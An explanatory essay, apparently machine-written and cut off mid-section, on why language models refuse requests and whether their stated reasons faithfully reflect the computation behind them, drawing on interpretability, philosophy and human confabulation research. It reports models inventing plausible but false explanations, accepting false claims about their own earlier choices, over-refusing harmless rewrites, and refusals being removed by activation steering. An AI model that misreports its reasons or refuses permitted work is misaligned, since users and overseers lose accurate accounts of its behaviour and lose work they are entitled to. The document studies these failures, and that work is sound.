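# Decisions and refusals in AI models, and whether models can explain them

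## What it means to ask a model why it refused

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models to answer requests but also to refuse some of them. A refusal is a response that declines all or part of what the user asked for. Refusals include safety refusals, where the request counts as harmful or forbidden, and knowledge refusals, where the model lacks the information to answer. If the user asks why it refused, the model will usually give a reason. It is hard to test how well such reasons match the computation behind the refusal, partly because the training that produces refusals also shapes the explanations.

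In an invented case, someone writes to a chatbot, "I've just taken over an office and my predecessor left with the key to the filing cabinet. How do I get it open without ruining the lock?" The model replies that it can't help with bypassing locks. When the user asks why it refused, it answers that such instructions could help someone get into property that isn't theirs, and that it couldn't confirm the user had any right to open the cabinet.

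A building manager might have given the same answer. But here it claims that the risk of theft and the missing proof of ownership each affected the model's output, and either claim could be false. The model might also have refused a user who pasted in a letter from the landlord. Or the words "open" and "lock" in one sentence may have been enough to cause the refusal, and the model might have answered a question about a jammed drawer.

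### How a model arrives at a refusal

The model first cuts the request into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token then passes through a stack of layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the two working parts of a layer in a transformer, the design behind current language models: attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within each position. At every layer and position the model holds a long list of numbers, its activation, and both parts work by adding to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

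$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ arrives from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the running sum once attention has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. In the cabinet case, the refusal begins when an opening such as "Sorry" comes out ahead of one such as "First". Nowhere along the way does the model file a reason that it could look up later.

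The tendency to open with "Sorry" comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text in general. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with target responses, making those responses more probable. If some of the pairs match a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model learns to refuse. Such pairs often need to make up only about 5% of the training set to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues.

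A model may learn to refuse more than harmful requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) worked with harmful training prompts, one of which asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. They had another model remove the harmful part of each prompt, which turned this one into a request to get into a filing cabinet "legally and securely". Before fine-tuning, an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. When harmless prompts carried four-fifths of the training weight, it still refused 71% of them, and 45% of loose paraphrases that had dropped details like the cabinet. Commercial assistants get much broader training, so these rates don't carry over to them. But a learned response to wording is still a serious alternative explanation to the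 one the model gave about the office cabinet.

Post-training also teaches models how to talk about their refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the first stage, the team records how a model reasons and answers with the written safety policy in its prompt, then trains on those records with the policy removed. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and each receives a reward of $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still score well on helpfulness by offering alternatives and a transparent, well-reasoned explanation. Both scores depend on the prompt and the final response, so an explanation that reads well earns reward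 whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

Two models could refuse the cabinet request in the same words but compute the refusal differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three post-training methods on three models and found that the method, and not only the data, changes how a model computes refusal.

### Reasons written before the answer and after it

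Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a model answering directly has to settle whether to refuse before its first response token. A reasoning model first writes text, often called a chain of thought, and the outcome could become fixed before that text starts, partway through it, or at the transition to the final answer. In experiments of this kind, "the decision" means the internal state or written step after which the outcome is largely fixed, and the term implies nothing about whether the model has a mind.

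A model's written reasoning can be a cause of its answer because the model uses that text as input for every token that follows. If the model writes "this might be a break-in" and then refuses, that sentence was part of the input that produced the refusal. But the sentence may have had no effect, because the outcome may have been fixed before the model wrote it.

An explanation given after a refusal can't have caused it. When the user asks why the model refused, the model runs again on a longer text that contains the request, the refusal and the new question, and its explanation has to fit the refusal. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, since explanations come from the same process as answers, without extra information about how the answer came about.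 Given the architecture, this conclusion is slightly too strong. Attention lets the new tokens draw on activations at earlier positions, including those that led to the refusal, so some trace of the original computation is available. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses that trace when it explains itself.

At least some models rely heavily on the transcript when explaining their earlier choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models pick the better of two texts, then told them they had picked the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4% to 33%. In a pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 called one response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen that response. Wu's human annotators missed 91% of such swaps. When Wu repeated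 the test with only a bare label of the first choice on record, without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also got significantly worse, but six stayed near-perfect. A model can therefore appear to remember its reasons when it is rereading them.

### Plausible, faithful, and faithful to what

Most of this research relies on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell wouldn't need one. If the office worker finds the answer about other people's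 property convincing, that is evidence only that the answer is plausible.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did so. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people but had to find its own way of doing them. The usual term for this is confabulation, a fluent explanation made up without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive.

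Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where it doesn't match the model. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. Even that is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

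People disagree partly about what an explanation should be faithful to. If a company says its model can give a robust account of its own decision logic, it could mean that the model can predict what it will do ("I'd help if you showed me the cabinet was yours") or name what influenced an output, such as the missing proof of ownership. It could also mean that the model can describe the internal steps between request and refusal. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps these meanings apart. Its experiments examine which parts of an input matter, which internal parts matter and what an internal feature represents. The paper distinguishes all of this from earlier work on whether models can describe their own outputs.

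A model can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. Claude's account of carrying the 1 predicts its answer to 36 + 59, because that method and the one it actually used both give 95, but the account is wrong about the steps. Likewise, a model could be right that proof of ownership would have changed its answer without being able to explain accurately how.

Barez and colleagues recommend checking self-reports by paraphrasing the question, sampling repeatedly and intervening on the model. For the cabinet refusal, the three kinds of account would have to meet different conditions:

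| The account | Rewording | Changed inputs | Intervention inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts what the model will do | The forecast stays the same, and stays right, across paraphrases | The model does help once the user adds proof of ownership, if that was the forecast | The forecast shifts when an experimenter changes the behaviour from inside (a forecast about the unaltered model can be right without this) |
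| Names what influenced the output | The model names the same factors each time | Taking out a named factor changes the outcome; taking out something irrelevant doesn't | Erasing the internal trace of that factor also changes the outcome |
| Describes the internal steps | The described steps stay the same wherever the model really does process the paraphrases alike | The steps change in the way the new input implies | Altering one step changes the later steps and the output as described |

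Rewording a request can be enough to show that a model's plausible reason for refusing is incomplete. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened more bluntly, writing in its reasoning that the information was disallowed. If that had been the whole reason, o3 would have refused both requests.

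The tests also have problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Small changes in punctuation can also flip an answer, and clumsy edits can cause refusals by making the text look unnatural. If an experimenter deletes "my predecessor left with the key" and the model's behaviour changes, the cause may be either the missing excuse or the odd sentence that remains. A fair test would compare many natural versions of the request and run each one several times.

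### Probes, steering and patching

Checking claims about a model's internal steps requires a way to read its activations. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. An experimenter could collect a model's activations on a few hundred requests, label each request harmful or harmless, train the probe on this data, and see how it classifies the cabinet request. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in the space of activations along which harmfulness varies.

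Steering changes the activations. A common recipe, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with refusal, takes the average activation over requests that the model refuses and subtracts the average over matched requests that it answers. The experimenter then adds some multiple of the resulting vector $v$ during a run:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The model might explain how to open the cabinet when α is negative, and refuse to share a soup recipe when α is large and positive. Such a result shows that the direction can influence refusal, but it doesn't reveal the whole mechanism, since the added vector may disturb several things at once.

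Patching copies activations from one run into another. Li and colleagues give the example of running a model on "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", putting an activation from the Rome run into the matching place in the Paris run, and seeing how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues used a related swap to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku takes a hidden intermediate step when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model output "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the state to get to the capital. For the cabinet, one could patch in activations from a version of the request that the model answers, and look for the place where the patch turns the refusal into help.

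Probes take the least compute of these tools and are the easiest to over-interpret. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that doesn't affect anything downstream. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from positions where patching no longer changed the prediction. Patching in the middle layers flipped predictions even at positions where probes recovered little information about the count.

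*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses in a language model, Gemma-2-9B. The researchers split the model's activations into thousands of features and identified the ones a true/false probe relied on most. Removing those that also ranked high for their effect on the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of its true/false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. So the probe had picked up something real, but much of what it read had little effect on the model's answers. In other cases, what a probe reads matches the model's behaviour closely. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that predicted a model's final answer before its written reasoning began, and steering the model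 along the same direction changed the answer.

If a probe clearly classifies the cabinet request as harmful, that would fit the model's stated reason but not confirm it. The next step would be to remove the signal the probe detected and see whether the model now helps. If it does, the signal probably contributed to the refusal. If it still refuses, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another path, as Barez and colleagues caution about this kind of test.

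## Arguments over whether a model decides or has reasons

Suppose an experimenter removes the harmfulness signal in the cabinet case and the model then explains how to open the lock. Some people will conclude that the model had refused because the request looked harmful. Others will accept the result but object that a program that outputs "Sorry" has no reasons and decides nothing. The two sides may agree on every fact of the experiment, since people can use "because" to make claims of very different strength.

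### A ladder of four claims

At its weakest, "the model refused because the request was harmful" means that the output depended on harmfulness, so the model would have answered a harmless but otherwise similar request. It can also mean that the model represented the request as harmful and that this representation caused the refusal. On a stronger reading, the model weighed the harm against other considerations, such as the user's need for the files. On the strongest, the model is committed to its reason and answerable for acting on it. Each reading is stronger than the one before, and different evidence bears on each.

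| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The model answers harmless requests worded almost like the harmful one | Refusals follow words like "lock", whatever the user wants |
| Internal cause | The activations carry a harmfulness signal, and changing it changes the outcome | A probe can read the signal, but changing it makes no difference |
| Weighing | A better reason to help offsets a greater risk of harm | One feature settles the outcome regardless of the rest |
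| Commitment | Disputed: perhaps the model applies the reason consistently and corrects itself when challenged | Disputed: some philosophers hold that no behaviour could settle it |

A system's refusals can depend on whether a request is harmful even if the system has no representation of harm. A filter that blocks every message containing "burgle" will block harmful requests more often than harmless ones, though it stores only a string of letters. Refusals also don't always depend on harm. The model that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmful prompts also refused every harmless rewrite.

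Weighing is harder to pin down. One could rate many requests for harm, $H$, and for the user's legitimate need, $N$, and fit the probability of refusal $p$ with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_H H - \beta_N N$$

If the weights on need and harm are both positive, more need offsets more harm. But a spam filter can add up evidence in the same way, and few people would say it weighs considerations. Someone who wants "weighing" to mean more than this could ask whether considerations that never came up in training also shift the outcome in a sensible direction.

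### Reasons as causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that explaining an action by its reason is a kind of causal explanation. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude", anything from a moral principle to a passing urge, toward actions of some kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson argued that the attitude and the belief must also cause the action. A man may want to lose weight and think exercise would help, yet exercise only for the company at the gym. In that case, the want and the belief aren't his reason for exercising, because they didn't cause him to exercise.

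Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and fitting it into a pattern of rules and conventions. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm near a turn, a movement we understand once we see it as signalling. Davidson replied that the driver could know he ought to signal, know how to do it, and raise his arm, but still have raised it for some other reason, and his action would fit the same pattern.

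That reply applies to a model's later explanations. An explanation that the model refused in order to protect other people's property fits the refusal into a familiar pattern, but it would fit just as well if the words "open" and "lock" had caused the refusal. On Davidson's view, the two cases differ in what caused the refusal, and steering and patching can detect that kind of difference.

Davidson also thought that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the act. By the same logic, a model's false account of a refusal doesn't show that there was no reason for it. A causal claim about one case also doesn't need a reliable law behind it. Anyone can see that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. o3 answered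 one request for pyrotechnic details and refused another for the same details, so harmful content wasn't sufficient for a refusal, but it may still have been among the causes when o3 did refuse.

Other parts of Davidson's account make it harder to credit models with reasons. He distinguished desires from simple dispositions such as solubility. Saying that something dissolved because it was soluble explains little compared with describing its crystalline structure. Saying that a model refused because it tends to refuse harmful requests is about as uninformative. A desire, by contrast, also shows in feelings and in actions other than the ones it explains. One could check whether a model's supposed aversion to harm appears in other tasks, such as choosing between two plans or editing someone's instructions, but it's much less clear how to check for feelings.

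Davidson acknowledged that having the right attitude and belief cause the right action isn't enough to define acting for a reason. The reason can cause the action by the wrong route, which is usually called a deviant causal chain, the term Speaks (2004) uses in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. For example, a model's representation of harm might make its writing more formal, and formal writing might make "Sorry" a likelier opening. Removing that representation would then make the model help instead of refusing, yet it would be odd to say that the model had refused for that reason. An experimenter therefore needs to trace the path from the representation to the refusal, as well as show that they are connected.

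### Three ways to credit a model with reasons

Davidson could take beliefs and desires for granted because he was writing about people. Whether a language model has any depends on what it takes to have them. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Daniel Dennett held that we can best predict some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone who expects the model to help once it "believes" that the user rents the office is taking that stance. Dennett thought that if the strategy predicts a system reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs in the ordinary sense, and there's no further inner fact to look for.

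People take the stance very easily. Freire and colleagues cite a classic animation by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. So a refusal that feels reasoned is weak evidence that the model had reasons. Successful prediction is better evidence. One could test "it refuses what it takes to be harmful" against "it refuses sentences that contain these words" on new requests, and count which forecast is right more often. The test has to be strict, because if a defender of the first forecast can explain every failure by saying that the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, the forecast will fit any behaviour.

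Functionalists, following Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, define a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, which other states it interacts with, and what it causes. The material doesn't matter, so silicon doesn't rule out mental states. Internal organisation matters more to functionalists than to Dennett. A lookup table could reproduce all of a model's refusals without containing anything that plays the role of a belief. A functionalist also wouldn't count an internal state as the belief that a request is harmful if it only raised the probability of "Sorry". The state should also affect what the model answers when asked whether the request is harmful, and which safer alternatives it offers.

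Compatibilists about free will hold that an action can be free even though it has causes, if those causes work in the right way. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version, the action has to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. If so, the fact that fixed arithmetic produces a refusal doesn't settle whether the refusal is free. That depends on whether the refusal would change if the reasons did. To test this in the cabinet case, one could add a letter from the landlord. A model that still refuses isn't responding to the user's right to open the cabinet. If it complies when given any letter, even an obvious forgery, it's responding to something that merely looks like a reason.

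### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that none of these positions makes a language model an agent. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency: the agent's actions express commitments that it can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard actions as one's own.
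3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models lack intrinsic intentionality and don't regard their outputs as their own, so they lack that free will.

He concludes that models aren't proper subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment. Negligence is harder for the premise to explain, because we also blame a nurse who forgets a dose, and forgetting doesn't seem to express anything. Keshet could answer that the nurse had undertaken to remember. More importantly, the premise concerns only responsibility. A toddler who reaches for a biscuit because she wants it acts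 for a reason without being morally responsible for anything. Likewise, a model could lack commitment even if the claims about dependence, internal cause and weighing were all true of it.

To explain the second premise, Keshet compares a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet calls this kind of meaning derived intentionality, and he thinks model outputs have no other kind. A functionalist would ask about the model's internal states instead. When a model classifies a harmless question as dangerous, later layers use that classification to produce a refusal, whether or not anyone ever reads the classification. That's more than a thermometer's display does, although a thermostat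 also acts on its own reading. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, but he doesn't say which physical arrangements would be enough, so it's hard to see how one would find out that a system has it.

Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's input-output behaviour doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply works better against behaviourism, because functionalists don't define mental states by inputs and outputs alone. Keshet could say instead that no organisation, internal or external, guarantees meaning. John Searle argued something close to this in 1980, when he claimed that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. But functionalists reject that claim, so Keshet would need a separate argument for it.

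Compatibilists should have the least trouble with the third premise. Keshet says that free will consists of acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and that it doesn't depend on indeterminism. Earlier in the paper, though, he cites Sartre and describes free will as a capacity to determine one's actions that can't be reduced to external causation alone. That standard sounds more demanding, and a critic could reasonably ask whether people meet it.

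The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is partly an empirical claim. Keshet points to the sampling rule that picks each token. The rule may always take the most likely token (greedy decoding), or it may draw at random from the whole distribution or from a shortlist. He says randomness makes outputs vary but doesn't make the model their author. That seems right, and a functionalist can agree. But suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 in the cabinet case. The random draw then makes little difference. If anything deserves to be called a decision, it happened in the layers that produced that probability. Greedy decoding removes the random draw entirely without settling whether the model decides.

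Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models learning to predict the next token of human text, always continuing from the correct earlier words, and he says that sampling plays no part in training. That is a fair description of the first stage, but the refusals of assistants such as GPT-5 also come from reinforcement learning on responses the model itself has sampled. His description of what the training objective captures, "statistical regularities in language use", therefore leaves out much of the process that produces refusals, though this doesn't show that the model's states mean anything to it.

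In response to compatibilists, Keshet argues that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, so that behaviour isn't under reasons-responsive control. He extends the point to reasoning models, which he says pick among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. Functionalists will deny that being governed by correlations rules out responding to reasons. A learned correlation between signs of harm and refusal may be how a model responds to harm, much as the firing of neurons is how a person does. An experiment can show whether refusals follow the reasons in new cases. Keshet also requires the model to recognise reasons *as* reasons, and it's much less clear what experiment would show that.

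I find no equally easy answer to his example about promises.

 

A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking one in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can confront them with what they said last week, and they then have to defend it or take it back. If someone pasted both of the model's statements into a new conversation and asked for a reconciliation, the model would probably write one, but without some form of memory the next conversation would have no record of it. Stable behavior alone does not show commitment, since a good vending machine is also stable, so a defender who locates the commitment in the model's weights, as a stable tendency to refuse across thousands of conversations, would have to show something more.

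Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also denies that models undertake commitments, but for a different reason. Fenoglio defines a commitment as a position within a human practice, where others can challenge what someone says and hold the speaker to it. When people use a language model, they do all the checking and bear all the accountability. Fenoglio accepts that models can sometimes predict their own behaviour or report on their internal states, but argues that such evidence can't establish a commitment, however capable the models become. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position.

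Keshet thinks the model lacks something internal, while Fenoglio thinks it lacks a place in an external practice. A company might meet Fenoglio's criterion but not Keshet's, because courts hold companies to their contracts even though a company presumably has no point of view of its own.

### How well people report their own reasons

People often misreport the causes of their behaviour, and both sides can use this in arguments about models. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

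In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The target answer was "Tide". Across eight such questions, memorising the related pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Almost none mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs.

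Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own judgements using shared theories about what usually causes what. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking participants to read a job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants then reported how each detail had affected their judgements, while observers who hadn't read the application guessed the effects from brief descriptions.

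| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The reports about intelligence were accurate, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could work out from a general description. However, these correlations compare group averages over only five details, so they provide little evidence about how well any one participant did.

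The authors also conceded that some participants may have been right that another influence mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study is about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing that the stockings' position had biased the comparison.

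Newer work finds much better self-knowledge in some conditions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine listed features, then report how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, did worse than the person who made them. This passes the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. But Morris and colleagues had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and every feature was in plain view, so nobody had to detect a hidden influence like the position of the stockings.

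In choice blindness experiments, researchers ask people to explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by the most generous count.

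Participants gave reasons for swapped faces that were about as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some reasons referred to features that only the wrong face had. Others fitted only the original choice. For example, one participant who was shown a solemn face said they had picked her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues saw that this could cast doubt on ordinary explanations too, since none of their measures of tone distinguished the invented reports from the rest.

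Some of those participants may have noticed more than they said. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with colour photographs and 41 participants, who reported 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84% afterwards. Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of those said they had assumed the swaps were part of it. Participants' pupils also widened more on swapped trials, including those where they said nothing. The evidence was weaker when Grassi and colleagues used faces, as the original study had. In that version, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time.

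People may be most likely to invent reasons for a decision when they have little evidence for it. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions that rest on weak internal evidence.

None of this excuses a model that gives a false reason. The office worker wants to know what would change the outcome, and hearing that shoppers give wrong reasons for choosing stockings doesn't help. People's explanations aren't always wrong either, as the study of homes and films shows. If people do answer from shared theories, a model could easily have learned the same theories from its training text.

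But human confabulation doesn't rule out that models decide or have reasons either. Johansson's participants had made real choices, even when they explained them wrongly, and nobody concludes from the stocking study that shoppers never act for reasons. A false report of why someone acted leaves open what caused the behaviour. The swap experiments also give reason for caution about Wu's version with language models. A model that accepts a false claim about its earlier choice may have no usable trace of that choice, or it may be going along with the user, as some of Grassi's participants went along with the experimenter.

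### What experiments can settle

Many open questions about a model's reasons don't depend on whether the model has agency. An experimenter could write 16 versions of the cabinet request, covering every combination of four yes-or-no details: whether the user has proof of the lease, whether the files belong to someone else, whether the user mentions avoiding damage, and whether the wording is blunt. Running each version 50 times would produce 800 responses, from which the experimenter could estimate how much each detail affects refusal. The experimenter could then ask the model how much weight it gave each detail and compare its answers with those estimates, as Morris and colleagues did with people.

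A second model could use only the same requests and responses to estimate how much weight the first model gave each detail. If the first model's reports are no more accurate than these estimates, there's no need to suppose that it has special access to its own processing. If they are more accurate, the next step is to change the internal signals for each detail and see whether both the refusals and the reports change accordingly.

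Parts of the commitment claim are testable too. If missing proof of ownership was the model's reason for refusing, it should also affect how the model handles requests about a locked car or a forgotten safe. Keshet and Fenoglio could accept that a model passed every such test and still deny that it is committed to anything. A functionalist might take the same result as good evidence that the model has reasons. But if the model keeps refusing after it gets the proof it said was missing, they can all agree that its stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

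## What models say when they refuse, and how users take it

Researchers can study a model's refusals by sending it requests and reading the replies, without access to its activations. This shows how often the model refuses and what reasons it gives, but not whether those reasons caused the refusal.

### The reasons models give

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm. Most came from a benchmark for testing refusals, and 68 came from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.5 then labelled the 3,200 responses using a codebook that two of the researchers had tried out by hand on 100 responses. In that sample, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels on the stated reason for 72 of 77 refusals.

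The codebook has three layers. The bottom layer records whether the user got what they asked for, regardless of what the model said, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then answer anyway. If the user got none of it, the middle layer records the main reason the model gave. The top layer records wording, such as whether the model apologised, condemned the request or offered other help.

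Overall, the models complied with 21% of requests, 17% in full and 4% in part. Li and colleagues count partial answers as compliance, though in each one the model also declined part of the request. Compliance rates ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. They varied even more by subject, with models declining 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice.

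The table gives the reasons behind the refusals, with an invented reply to the cabinet request for each.

| Stated reason | How it might sound | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the act is harmful, wrong or illegal | "I can't help, because this could let someone steal." | 70% |
| None (a bare refusal) | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Policy: the model's rules forbid it | "My guidelines don't let me discuss opening locks." | 6% |
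| Capacity: the model is unable to do it | "I can't see the lock, so I can't tell you how it opens." | 1% |

Refusals differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its. The only other models that usually gave no reason were Llama 3.1 8B (77%) and Llama 3.1 70B (68%). These three models are older than the rest and often used a stock sentence, which Li and colleagues suggest could come from cruder safety training.

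The codebook also allows only one reason per refusal. If a model gives several, the coder records the one closest to the refusing phrase. In the cabinet case, the model later mentioned both the risk of theft and its inability to confirm the user's rights. If it had given both in the refusal itself, their order could have determined whether the coder recorded ethics or capacity. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how often ethics was the only reason a model gave.

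Models rarely cite capacity as a reason for refusing in these results, partly because every prompt was harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used 60 questions that each asked for a negative verdict on a class of real institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. Two AI coding agents sorted the refusals by stated reason. They agreed that 53 of the 60 cited a lack of knowledge, along the lines of "I would be guessing", and there were none that both agents classed as citing a moral reason.

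This was one narrow set of questions, and both coders ran on versions of Claude Opus, so they could share blind spots. The wording of a refusal also can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge to answer, because a model that avoids criticising institutions might also say that it would only be guessing. One could test this by giving the model inspection reports that clearly single out one institution. If the model still refuses to name it, missing knowledge wasn't the whole reason.

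### When a filter refuses instead

In 2% of cases, Li and colleagues got an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request, rather than a reply from the model. Many companies run such filters as separate programs that check what goes into the model or what comes out. A blocked request may never have reached the model, or the model may have written a full answer that the filter withheld.

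Li and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis of reasons because there was no text from the model to code. They also couldn't code another 0.5% of responses because GPT-5.5 refused to classify them. Counting every missing label as a refusal by the model under test would have attributed two other systems' decisions to it.

Users can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a filter blocks the cabinet request and the app shows "Sorry, we can't help with this." If the user then asks the model why it refused, the model could reply with a sensible paragraph about theft, even though it didn't refuse. Some of the models Wu tested elaborated on choices they hadn't made, so a model might well explain a refusal that wasn't its own. One has to check that the model produced the refusal before asking whether its explanation is faithful.

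### What developers want a refusal to disclose

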